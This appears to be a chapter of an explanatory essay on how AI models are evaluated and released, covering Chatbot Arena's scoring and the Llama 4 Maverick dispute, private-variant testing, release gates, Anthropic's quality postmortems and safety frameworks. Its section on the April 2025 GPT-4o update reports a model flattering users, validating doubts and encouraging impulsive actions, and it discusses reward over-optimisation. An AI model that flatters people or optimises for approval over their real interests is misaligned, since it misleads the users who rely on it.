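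For a verified run, contestants publish their whole program in a form that ARC Prize can start with one click. The foundation inspects the code and runs it on semi-private puzzles instead of the public ones. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private scores are close, within 3 percentage points for ARC-AGI-2. This rule is meant to catch programs that fit only the public puzzles, but it is strict for small tests. With 120 puzzles in each set, for example, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 6.5 points for a program that solves half of them. Such a program would miss the 3-point range by chance more often than not, even without overfitting.

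Secure joint computation would remove the need to send questions to the developer in readable form. The developer loads encrypted weights and the evaluator loads encrypted questions into a sealed part of a processor. An agreed program runs the test there, and only the score comes out. The hardware also signs a statement identifying the program, and both sides can publish digital fingerprints of their files in advance. An outsider can then confirm that two models were given the same questions, or that the evaluator didn't change the answer key after seeing the results. The fingerprints don't show whether the answer key was correct or whether customers get the weights that were tested.

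A benchmark of unsolved problems has no answer key that could be stolen or contain errors. In Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, a program checks each proposed solution and a mathematician confirms it before it counts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that each model gets four attempts per problem, with web search and a limit of a million output tokens. The questions can be public, and other mathematicians can check published solutions. The design suits only problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find, and a model that solves none of them scores zero even if it came close.

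## Chatbot Arena and the choice among private versions

An answer key is little help in judging whether an email reads well or an explanation is clear. Arena, a website that launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and used the name LMArena in 2025, asks its visitors to judge instead. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it as an academic project, and AI companies soon competed to lead its ranking. Companies can also test unreleased models on the site and see the scores privately before deciding what to release. This makes the site a tool for internal as well as external evaluation, because the same voters help a developer choose a version and then rank that version.

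### From votes to scores

A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Visitors can also chat with named models, but LMArena doesn't count votes from those chats towards the ranking.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena avoids this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a strength θ such that

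*P(A beats B) = θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B)*

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as other models link them through a chain of battles. Arena converts each strength to a score, *R* = 1000 + 400 · log₁₀ θ, so the formula becomes

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

Suppose A scores 1300 and B scores 1200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is 0.56. A's probability of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%. With a lead of 400 points, the probability would be 91%, and with a lead of 10 points, only 51.4%.

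The leading models have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. That corresponds to a gap of 56 rating points, or about three points per place.

Chance can easily move a score by more than that. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of √(0.25/3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. In an even match, one point of Arena score changes the probability of winning by about 0.14 percentage points, so the score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Its 95% margin is about 12 points either way, or roughly four places in each direction.

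### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, including Maverick. A different version of Maverick, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place on Arena. People who tried the released model were puzzled because it seemed weaker than some models ranked below Maverick.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model built to appeal to human preferences, and that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site and said it would change its rules.

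Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the difficulty of reproducing Llama 4's results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Such differences can make a model's quality uneven, as the faults in serving software did with Kimi K2. But they can't explain the Arena result, which came from a separate version of the model.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved.

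LeCun was starting his own company and had criticised Meta's AI strategy, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But LMArena had confirmed nine months earlier that the high-ranking Maverick was a special version. LeCun's claim is broader because it covers several benchmarks. Each score may have been an accurate measurement of some version of Llama 4, but a reader would have assumed that they all came from the same model.

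### Who tested in private

Meta had tried many versions on Arena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 model providers, mainly from January 2024 to April 2025. The public records left out private models, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025, in which they asked each model who had trained it. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions didn't affect the ranking.

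The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that can interpret images. They found no private models from academic groups.

A model's answer about its own origin isn't fully reliable. Several of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT, and two of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from a single answer each. The count could therefore be slightly wrong, but many of the models named Meta dozens of times, and LMArena didn't dispute the number in its reply to the study.

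In its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the charge that it had an unstated policy of favouring large companies. It pointed out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and said any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which supports the researchers' suspicion that some developers hadn't known they could.

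Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes on the leaderboard. They began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. LMArena was becoming a company whose value depended on trust in its ranking. It noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere had submitted some of the nine for the study.

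### Two copies of one model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

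LMArena, which gave the lower score as 1054, correctly objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. The intervals extend about 20 points on either side of each score, which implies a standard error of about 15 points for the gap. Two equal models would therefore score at least 17 points apart about one time in four.

For the two versions of the 32B model, the same calculation gives the gap a standard error of about 17 points. Two equally preferred models would show a gap of at least 38 points only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. The preference was modest, since a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes.

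A gap between scores can be harmful even if it is only noise, because a company that may choose which score to publish can pick one that is high by chance. A confidence interval doesn't help readers who look only at the rank. In 2025, Arena's ranks accounted for overlapping intervals, so models could tie, but by March 2026, according to Hays and colleagues, the site no longer allowed ties.

Hays and colleagues prove that a company can gain from submitting extra copies of a model even if every score is public. Each copy gives the company another chance of a lucky score. It also changes the opponents that every model faces. This can help or hurt the company, but they show that the effect is small when there are many votes. Copying therefore benefits the company when its model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. In simulations based on Arena data, one or a few copies substantially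 improved some models' best rank.

### How much of the best score is luck

To estimate the effect of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants have an average true score of 1200. When the developer tested 20 variants and published the best one, the score was about 50 points higher than without private testing. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix.

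LMArena disputed the researchers' claim of a gain of more than 100 points. In its simulation, which started from real Arena data, a developer that tested 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gained only about 11 points. LMArena also criticised the researchers in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, for drawing scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width instead of simulating votes. That criticism no longer applies, because the paper now describes simulated battles with Bradley-Terry scores. However, the researchers still had to assume how much the variants differ.

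The note's other, more important objection is that variants can get different scores by luck or because voters prefer some of them, and only differences due to luck make the published score wrong. The note calls helping developers find their best model "part of a benchmark's job".

The average highest score among *N* scores, used earlier to calculate the inflation from repeated testing on an ordinary benchmark, can also separate the two effects. For 27 variants, the highest score is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The table assumes 3,000 votes per variant, and its first column gives the standard deviation of the variants' true scores.

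| True spread between variants (points) | Best score's lead over the average variant | Part voters really prefer | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

When the variants differ more, choosing the best one raises the score more, and less of the gain is due to luck. The 50-point gain for 20 variants implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, about 3 of the 50 points would be due to luck.

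LMArena is therefore right that the simulation greatly overstates the error in the published score. But private testing does give a company a higher rank than it would get if it had to submit a single version without seeing any votes, as Singh and colleagues argue. Even the smaller error matters, because 12 points can be worth about four places on the leaderboard.

Fresh votes reduce the part due to luck, because they are cast after the developer has made its choice. How quickly this happens depends on whether Arena keeps the earlier votes. If Arena discards them, the bias disappears at once. If it pools 3,000 earlier votes with 2,000 fresh ones, the score of the top-scoring variant out of 27 identical ones would still be 7.6 points too high on average. With 12,000 fresh votes instead of 2,000, it would be 2.5 points too high.

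### What fresh votes leave in place

A version that people prefer because of its tone, length or formatting will keep winning on new prompts from new visitors. LMArena points out that about 70% of the prompts each month are new, so no company can predict and prepare for them, however many variants it tests. New prompts protect against memorised answers, but a developer can learn what voters like without knowing their next question. Training on the test task is a similar problem, because new questions in the same format don't reveal it either.

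LMArena considers this kind of learning "a positive thing" because it helps models suit millions of people. That is reasonable if the voters resemble the people who will use the model. Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. A company choosing a model to review contracts would therefore learn little from these votes. LMArena has worked on statistical methods that separate the effects of style from other reasons for a vote, which could help such a company.

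Companies learn voters' preferences from the conversations as well as the scores. In each battle, the visitor's prompt goes to two models, whose developers can collect it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with public weights but restrictive licences together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open models received 8.9%.

LMArena answered that open models took part in 40.9% of the activity and that the researchers had left out well-known ones such as Llama. Most of this dispute is about definitions, since the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Whichever total is used, two companies had about two fifths of the data between them.

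Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of sampled battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. Testing private variants also increased a company's share of prompts. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

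To find out how useful Arena data could be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between the copy's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
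|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's claim of a 112% relative gain comes from the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard isn't Arena, because ArenaHard uses fixed questions and a language model in place of human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. But that figure applies to ordinary models, and training on Arena data may improve a model's results more with GPT-4o as the judge than with human voters. If visitors had voted as GPT-4o did, the gain would have been about 200 Arena points, more than three times the gap between first and 20th place. The study has no human votes to confirm a gain of that size.

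The experiment shows that Arena data can be much more useful than general training data for answering Arena's kind of prompt. The improvement may still be useful elsewhere, because a model could become much better at explaining things to people without scoring higher on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

### When models leave the site

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a model's strength stays the same from battle to battle, but Arena's prompts have changed. Over 80% were in English in April 2023, and little more than half were by January 2025. A model that was good at Russian would have gained from this change only if it was still taking part in battles.

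Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They also ran a simulation with four models in which one kind of task gradually replaced another. Removing one model halfway through changed the order of the whole ranking, because its old results still affected the others' scores. They chose the models' strengths to illustrate the problem, so the simulation can't show how much retiring models distorted Arena's real ranking. LMArena agreed that it should state more clearly which models had left.

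### The rules now in force

LMArena changed its rules within weeks of the study and has since tightened some of them. The table compares its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) with its policy of 30 April 2026 (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

| Subject | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants | No fixed limit, subject to capacity | No fixed limit, subject to capacity |
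| Votes before a public model gets a score | 3,000, or fewer if its rank is already clear | At least 1,000, typically more |
| Which scores count as preliminary after release | Those of models from a group of more than ten tested in parallel | Those of all models tested anonymously before release |
| Fresh votes needed to remove the mark | 2,000 | "Enough", with no number |
| Minimum access after listing | Two weeks | 30 days |
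| Models listed before their public release | No provision | The company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model |

The 2026 rules would make a repeat of the Maverick episode harder. If a company gets a score for an unreleased model and then releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it has tested the released model. A public list now also shows which models no longer take part in battles.

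Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger measures, namely publishing the score of every private variant and strictly limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena adopted neither. A company can still withdraw a private model during testing, and the public ranking contains no information about variants that are never released. The lower minimum number of votes also makes scores more subject to luck. At 1,000 votes, a score has a standard error of 11 points, so the highest score among 27 identical variants would be about 22 points too high until new votes corrected it.

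Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which each company ranks its own models in advance. If the votes produce a different order, the models that are out of order all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1052 and the second 1069, both get 1052. If the first scores higher, both scores stand. Either way, the company's best result is no higher than the first copy's score, so entering the second copy gives it no extra chance of a lucky win. The method can penalise a company that honestly misjudges its models, but in simulations it made the overall ranking more accurate even when companies made some mistakes.

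### Paid testing

Arena has since become a business and raised $100 million in seed funding. Briefly's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, which excerpts a TechCrunch article, reports a valuation of $1.7 billion. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had already run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by its second anniversary.

Some companies in Arena's public ranking now pay it for private evaluations. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that even the appearance of favouring these customers could damage the trust Arena's business depends on. Arena answers that visitors decide the ranking without knowing which models they are judging. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* explains that the paid product uses the same voting system as the public leaderboard, and that only anonymous votes count towards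 official rankings.

Blind voting makes it hard for Arena to sell a better result in any one battle, but it doesn't prevent a paying company from testing more variants or receiving more conversations to learn from. Arena's policy is to share conversations from private tests with the developers. The policy doesn't explain how Arena divides its limited testing capacity between companies that pay and those that don't. No evidence has emerged that any company has bought a higher rank.

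Outsiders can check part of Arena's work, because the software that calculates the ranking is public. In 2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, which would let anyone recalculate the scores. Under the 2026 policy, it promises to release only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". Even a complete set of public votes wouldn't show how many private versions a company tried before choosing the one on the leaderboard.

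## How test results decide which version ships

After a developer uses benchmark scores or Arena votes to choose its best candidate, it must decide whether that candidate should replace the version people already use. Companies usually decide in stages, starting with automatic tests and ending with tests on live users.

### From candidate to product

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests ChatGPT updates before release. Engineers try many small changes separately, combine them into one candidate and run automatic tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests can block the launch. Finally, a small number of users try the candidate in an A/B test, and OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they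 prefer and how they use the model.

A/B tests can also measure what users do with a model's output. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor tracks the share of its agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. A language model also reads the user's next message to judge whether they were satisfied. Someone who moves on to another feature probably was, and someone who pastes in an error report probably wasn't. In one A/B test, a more expensive model for summarising long conversations made almost no difference, so Cursor didn't adopt it.

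In a staged rollout, a small "canary" group gets the new version first. If nothing goes wrong, the company widens access and continues monitoring. Cursor's software raises an alert when unexplained tool errors pass a fixed limit, or when ordinary errors such as timeouts rise well above their usual rate for a given tool and model.

| Stage | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Loss of an ability that someone has written a test for | Unforeseen behaviour, and faults in the live servers |
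| Expert trial use | Odd tone, style or working habits | Rare faults and small changes in accuracy |
| A/B test | Changes in what users prefer, keep or abandon | Harm that users enjoy, or that develops over months |
| Staged rollout | Crashes, delays and other faults of the live system | Faults too rare to show up in the first group |
| Monitoring | Problems that grow or that many people report | Problems that users don't notice |

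Some companies go through these stages quickly. Cursor trains its Composer model on users' interactions and can ship a new checkpoint about every five hours if its test suites show no significant regressions. At that pace, a developer who compares each checkpoint only with the one before could miss a slow decline. Few tests can detect a loss of 0.3 points, but 20 such losses add up to 6 points. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

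### Why "no test may get worse" fails

A rule that no test score may fall can block the release of a better version when there are many tests. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one has an even chance of scoring lower on any test, so it would pass 50 independent tests about once in a quadrillion attempts. A version that is better on every test by one standard error of the difference would pass all 50 about once in 5,600 attempts.

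The developer could instead count only statistically significant drops, using a threshold that gives each test a 5% false-alarm rate. For an equally good version, the probability of at least one false alarm is then

*1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ = 92%*

On average there would be 2.5 false alarms. Real tests overlap, so their false alarms tend to occur together, and the probability of having any is somewhat lower. A developer with about 50 priority benchmarks would still see false alarms in most releases.

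Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the overall probability of a false alarm to about 5%, but the tests would miss more real damage. In the earlier example of a paired test on 500 items, the standard error was 1.4 points. The stricter threshold requires a drop of 4.3 points instead of 2.3, so the test would detect a true 3-point loss only 17% of the time instead of 69%.

Anthropic evidently doesn't apply the simple rule. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while its predecessor had scored 80.9%, a difference of half a task out of 500.

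A rule for individual questions would be even less workable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six updates on six benchmarks and finds that a new version can get some questions wrong that the old version got right, even if average accuracy rises. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which questions these were.

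### Reruns, weights and gates

Rerunning failed tests removes many false alarms. If the developer acts only on a test that fails twice, and the two results are independent, the chance of a false alarm across 50 tests falls from 92% to about 12%. The chance of detecting the true 3-point loss also falls, from 69% to 48%. A rerun on the same items changes only the run-to-run noise, so an alarm caused by an unlucky choice of items may well return. Using fresh items avoids this. Rerunning only the failures also biases the overall result upward, because the developer never rechecks the tests that the new version passed by luck.

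The developer can also consider all the results together. If 50 independent tests each have a standard error of 1.4 points, their plain average has a standard error of only 0.2 points, so a general improvement of half a point would be visible even if no single test could detect it. In practice, developers give some abilities more weight than others. Lambert reports in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that Ai2 released an Olmo 3 checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, programming and reasoning instead of the ones that did best on chat tests graded by a language model.

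However, an average can hide a serious failure, since a 20-point drop on one of 50 tests lowers it by only 0.4 points. Developers therefore need a few firm release gates for failures they would not accept in exchange for gains elsewhere. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes testing such gates by damaging a system on purpose. Removing important safety rules from a program that sorts support tickets cut its compliance with policy by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on another, and the gates blocked both versions. They also blocked a subtler change that lowered compliance by only 2 points on one dataset, or about one of its 60 tickets. Gates this sensitive would probably block some harmless versions too.

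*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that 36 of 38 test runs at another company over four weeks ended in approval and two in a rollback. These numbers alone don't show whether the 36 deserved approval. The share of accepted updates that turn out not to be improvements is more informative, and *BRIDGE* (2026) uses this measure for its proposed gate, which tests an update chosen from many candidates.

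### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a new version, and by the next day every user had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one published example, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

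The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others it uses in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

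Before the launch, the automatic tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no launch test measured sycophancy. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague impression, and it launched the model because users had responded well.

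OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
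- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process.
- Expert trial use counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

### Missing tests or misplaced weight?

Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust automatic tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. OpenAI accepts that it should have paid more attention to its testers, but it also blames gaps in its tests.

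The A/B result deserved less weight than it got, because thumbs ratings were both part of the training signal and one of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval will probably earn more of it in a test, whether or not its answers are better for people. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. Unlike an overfitted model, an over-optimised one does improve on the measure, even with new users, but the measure no longer tracks the goal. More users in the A/B test would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer. Lambert cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model stood in for human preferences and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As training against a small model continued, the scores it gave kept rising, while the large model's scores peaked and then fell.

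A sycophancy test could have measured the problem that the testers sensed. But developers can't write a test for every problem in advance, so they also have experts try the model to catch the rest. Letting any vague unease block a launch would bring back the problem of false alarms, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt the same way about updates that turned out well. Still, OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little if staff had spent another week finding out what felt wrong. On the evidence available at the time, giving the testers' unease too little weight was a more avoidable mistake than not having a sycophancy test.

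The fast rollout made the consequences worse because the update reached everyone in about a day, while the problem took about three days to become clear. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, though complaints might have taken longer to accumulate.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

A product can get worse even if the model's weights stay the same. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

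- A routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts.
- A wrong setting occasionally made improbable tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- A fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed it in August.

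The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all those answers had been wrong, a model that normally scores 60% would have lost only half a point, far too little to notice on a 500-item test. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. On the same assumption, the score would have dropped by nearly 10 points, but only a test running on the live system during that hour could have measured the drop. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and their later messages tended to go to the same wrong servers, so some people could be affected repeatedly even when the average rate was low.

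Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary groups. It says its tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

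In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, each of which got past the release process for a different reason.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, judging that much shorter waits were worth the slightly worse results its tests had shown. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had misjudged the tradeoff, although its tests had measured it correctly.

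A change to Claude was meant to clear its old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity. Instead, from 26 March, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff, because it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

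On 16 April, after several weeks of tests had shown no regressions, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it was less likely to be the kind of false alarm that running many tests can easily produce. Withdrawing one instruction also had little downside, and Anthropic did so on 20 April. It now runs a broad suite of tests for every change to the prompt. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change has to run for some time before wider release.

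### Public scores and useful work

These release tests are useful only if they measure something that matters to users. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this for SWE-bench Verified. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human solutions that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this correction, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

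Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse than Anthropic's models on code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review.

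*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines how developers' own work changed when they switched models. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared changes in the work of 297 Fable users with changes over the same dates among 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. Hua estimated that access to Fable raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 points (95% range −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

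These acceptance rates had little room to rise, because over 90% of the pull requests were already accepted. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged were accepted by their own authors, so acceptance is a weak measure of quality. Hua also checked measures with more room to improve, such as acceptance within an hour, and found no significant change. She suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do.

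In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or without AI. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Newer models produced better work on their own, but the quality of people's work with them didn't improve, perhaps because people stopped once the result was good enough.

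The two studies conflict less than Hua's title suggests. Taking 8% less time per task would let someone finish about 9% more tasks in the same hours. Hua estimates that the number of pull requests accepted per week rises 2.4% after an upgrade, with a range of −4.9% to +10.2%, so a 9% gain is still possible. Merali also compared models by release date and training computation, not by benchmark score. Neither study establishes how much more useful work people get done with each extra benchmark point.

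Private tests may better predict how models perform in live use. Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that CursorBench, which is built from real programming sessions at Cursor, ranks models more like the company's live measurements than public benchmarks do. On some public tests, Anthropic's small Haiku model matches or beats GPT-5. But outsiders can't check the comparison because Cursor's tasks and user data are private.

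On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), Lambert writes that he barely looked at their benchmark scores. After several days of use, he found that Claude usually understood loosely worded requests, while Codex needed more detailed instructions and sometimes skipped files. Codex seemed slightly better at finding bugs. He preferred Claude overall, but friends he trusts strongly preferred Codex.

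Opus and Codex scored almost 12 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, although Lambert later called the differences between the headline scores "tiny". Dubach's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives 65.4% for Opus, and the blog VibecodedThis gives 77.3% for Codex. Longer time limits alone had raised GPT-5.2's score on this benchmark by as much, so differences between the companies' setups could account for much of the gap. Even if the gap was real, it didn't predict which model Lambert would prefer for his mix of tasks.

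### Private judgement or published criteria

This evidence supports developers who rely heavily on private tests and judgement. They can test the work their customers do, keep the questions out of training data and change the tests as usage changes. They can also consider qualities that scores measure poorly. Cursor worked on Composer 2.5's communication style and on how much effort it spends on each task because it found that both matter in real use. A published target also encourages developers to build for it, as Meta did with the Arena version of Llama 4.

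The drawback of private judgement is that a company that wants to launch can decide that bad results matter less after seeing them, and outsiders may never know. OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o became public only because the update failed. Criteria fixed and published in advance let outsiders see when a company does this. They matter most where users bear the harm, which is also why companies publish safety thresholds for dangerous abilities.

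Private tests can't replace every use of public benchmarks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that public benchmarks allow reproducible comparisons between systems before anyone deploys them, while field trials show what happens in a particular workplace. A buyer could shortlist systems by their public scores, then try the best ones on its own work.

A company can publish its release criteria while keeping its test questions private. Before testing a version, it could state which kinds of failure will block the launch and how large a drop in score counts as a failure. Afterwards, it could list any criterion it overrode and any serious objection from its testers, and explain why it went ahead. Outsiders would still have to trust the scores, but they could see whether the company had followed its own rules.

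## Outside evaluators in decisions about dangerous abilities

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or speeding up AI research. A framework names the abilities the company will test for, sets a threshold for each and states what the company will do when a model reaches it. According to METR's *Updates*, the companies with published frameworks by February 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

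### From a test result to a safeguard

When a model reaches a threshold, the company may have to add safeguards, delay release or pause training. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level in biology needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

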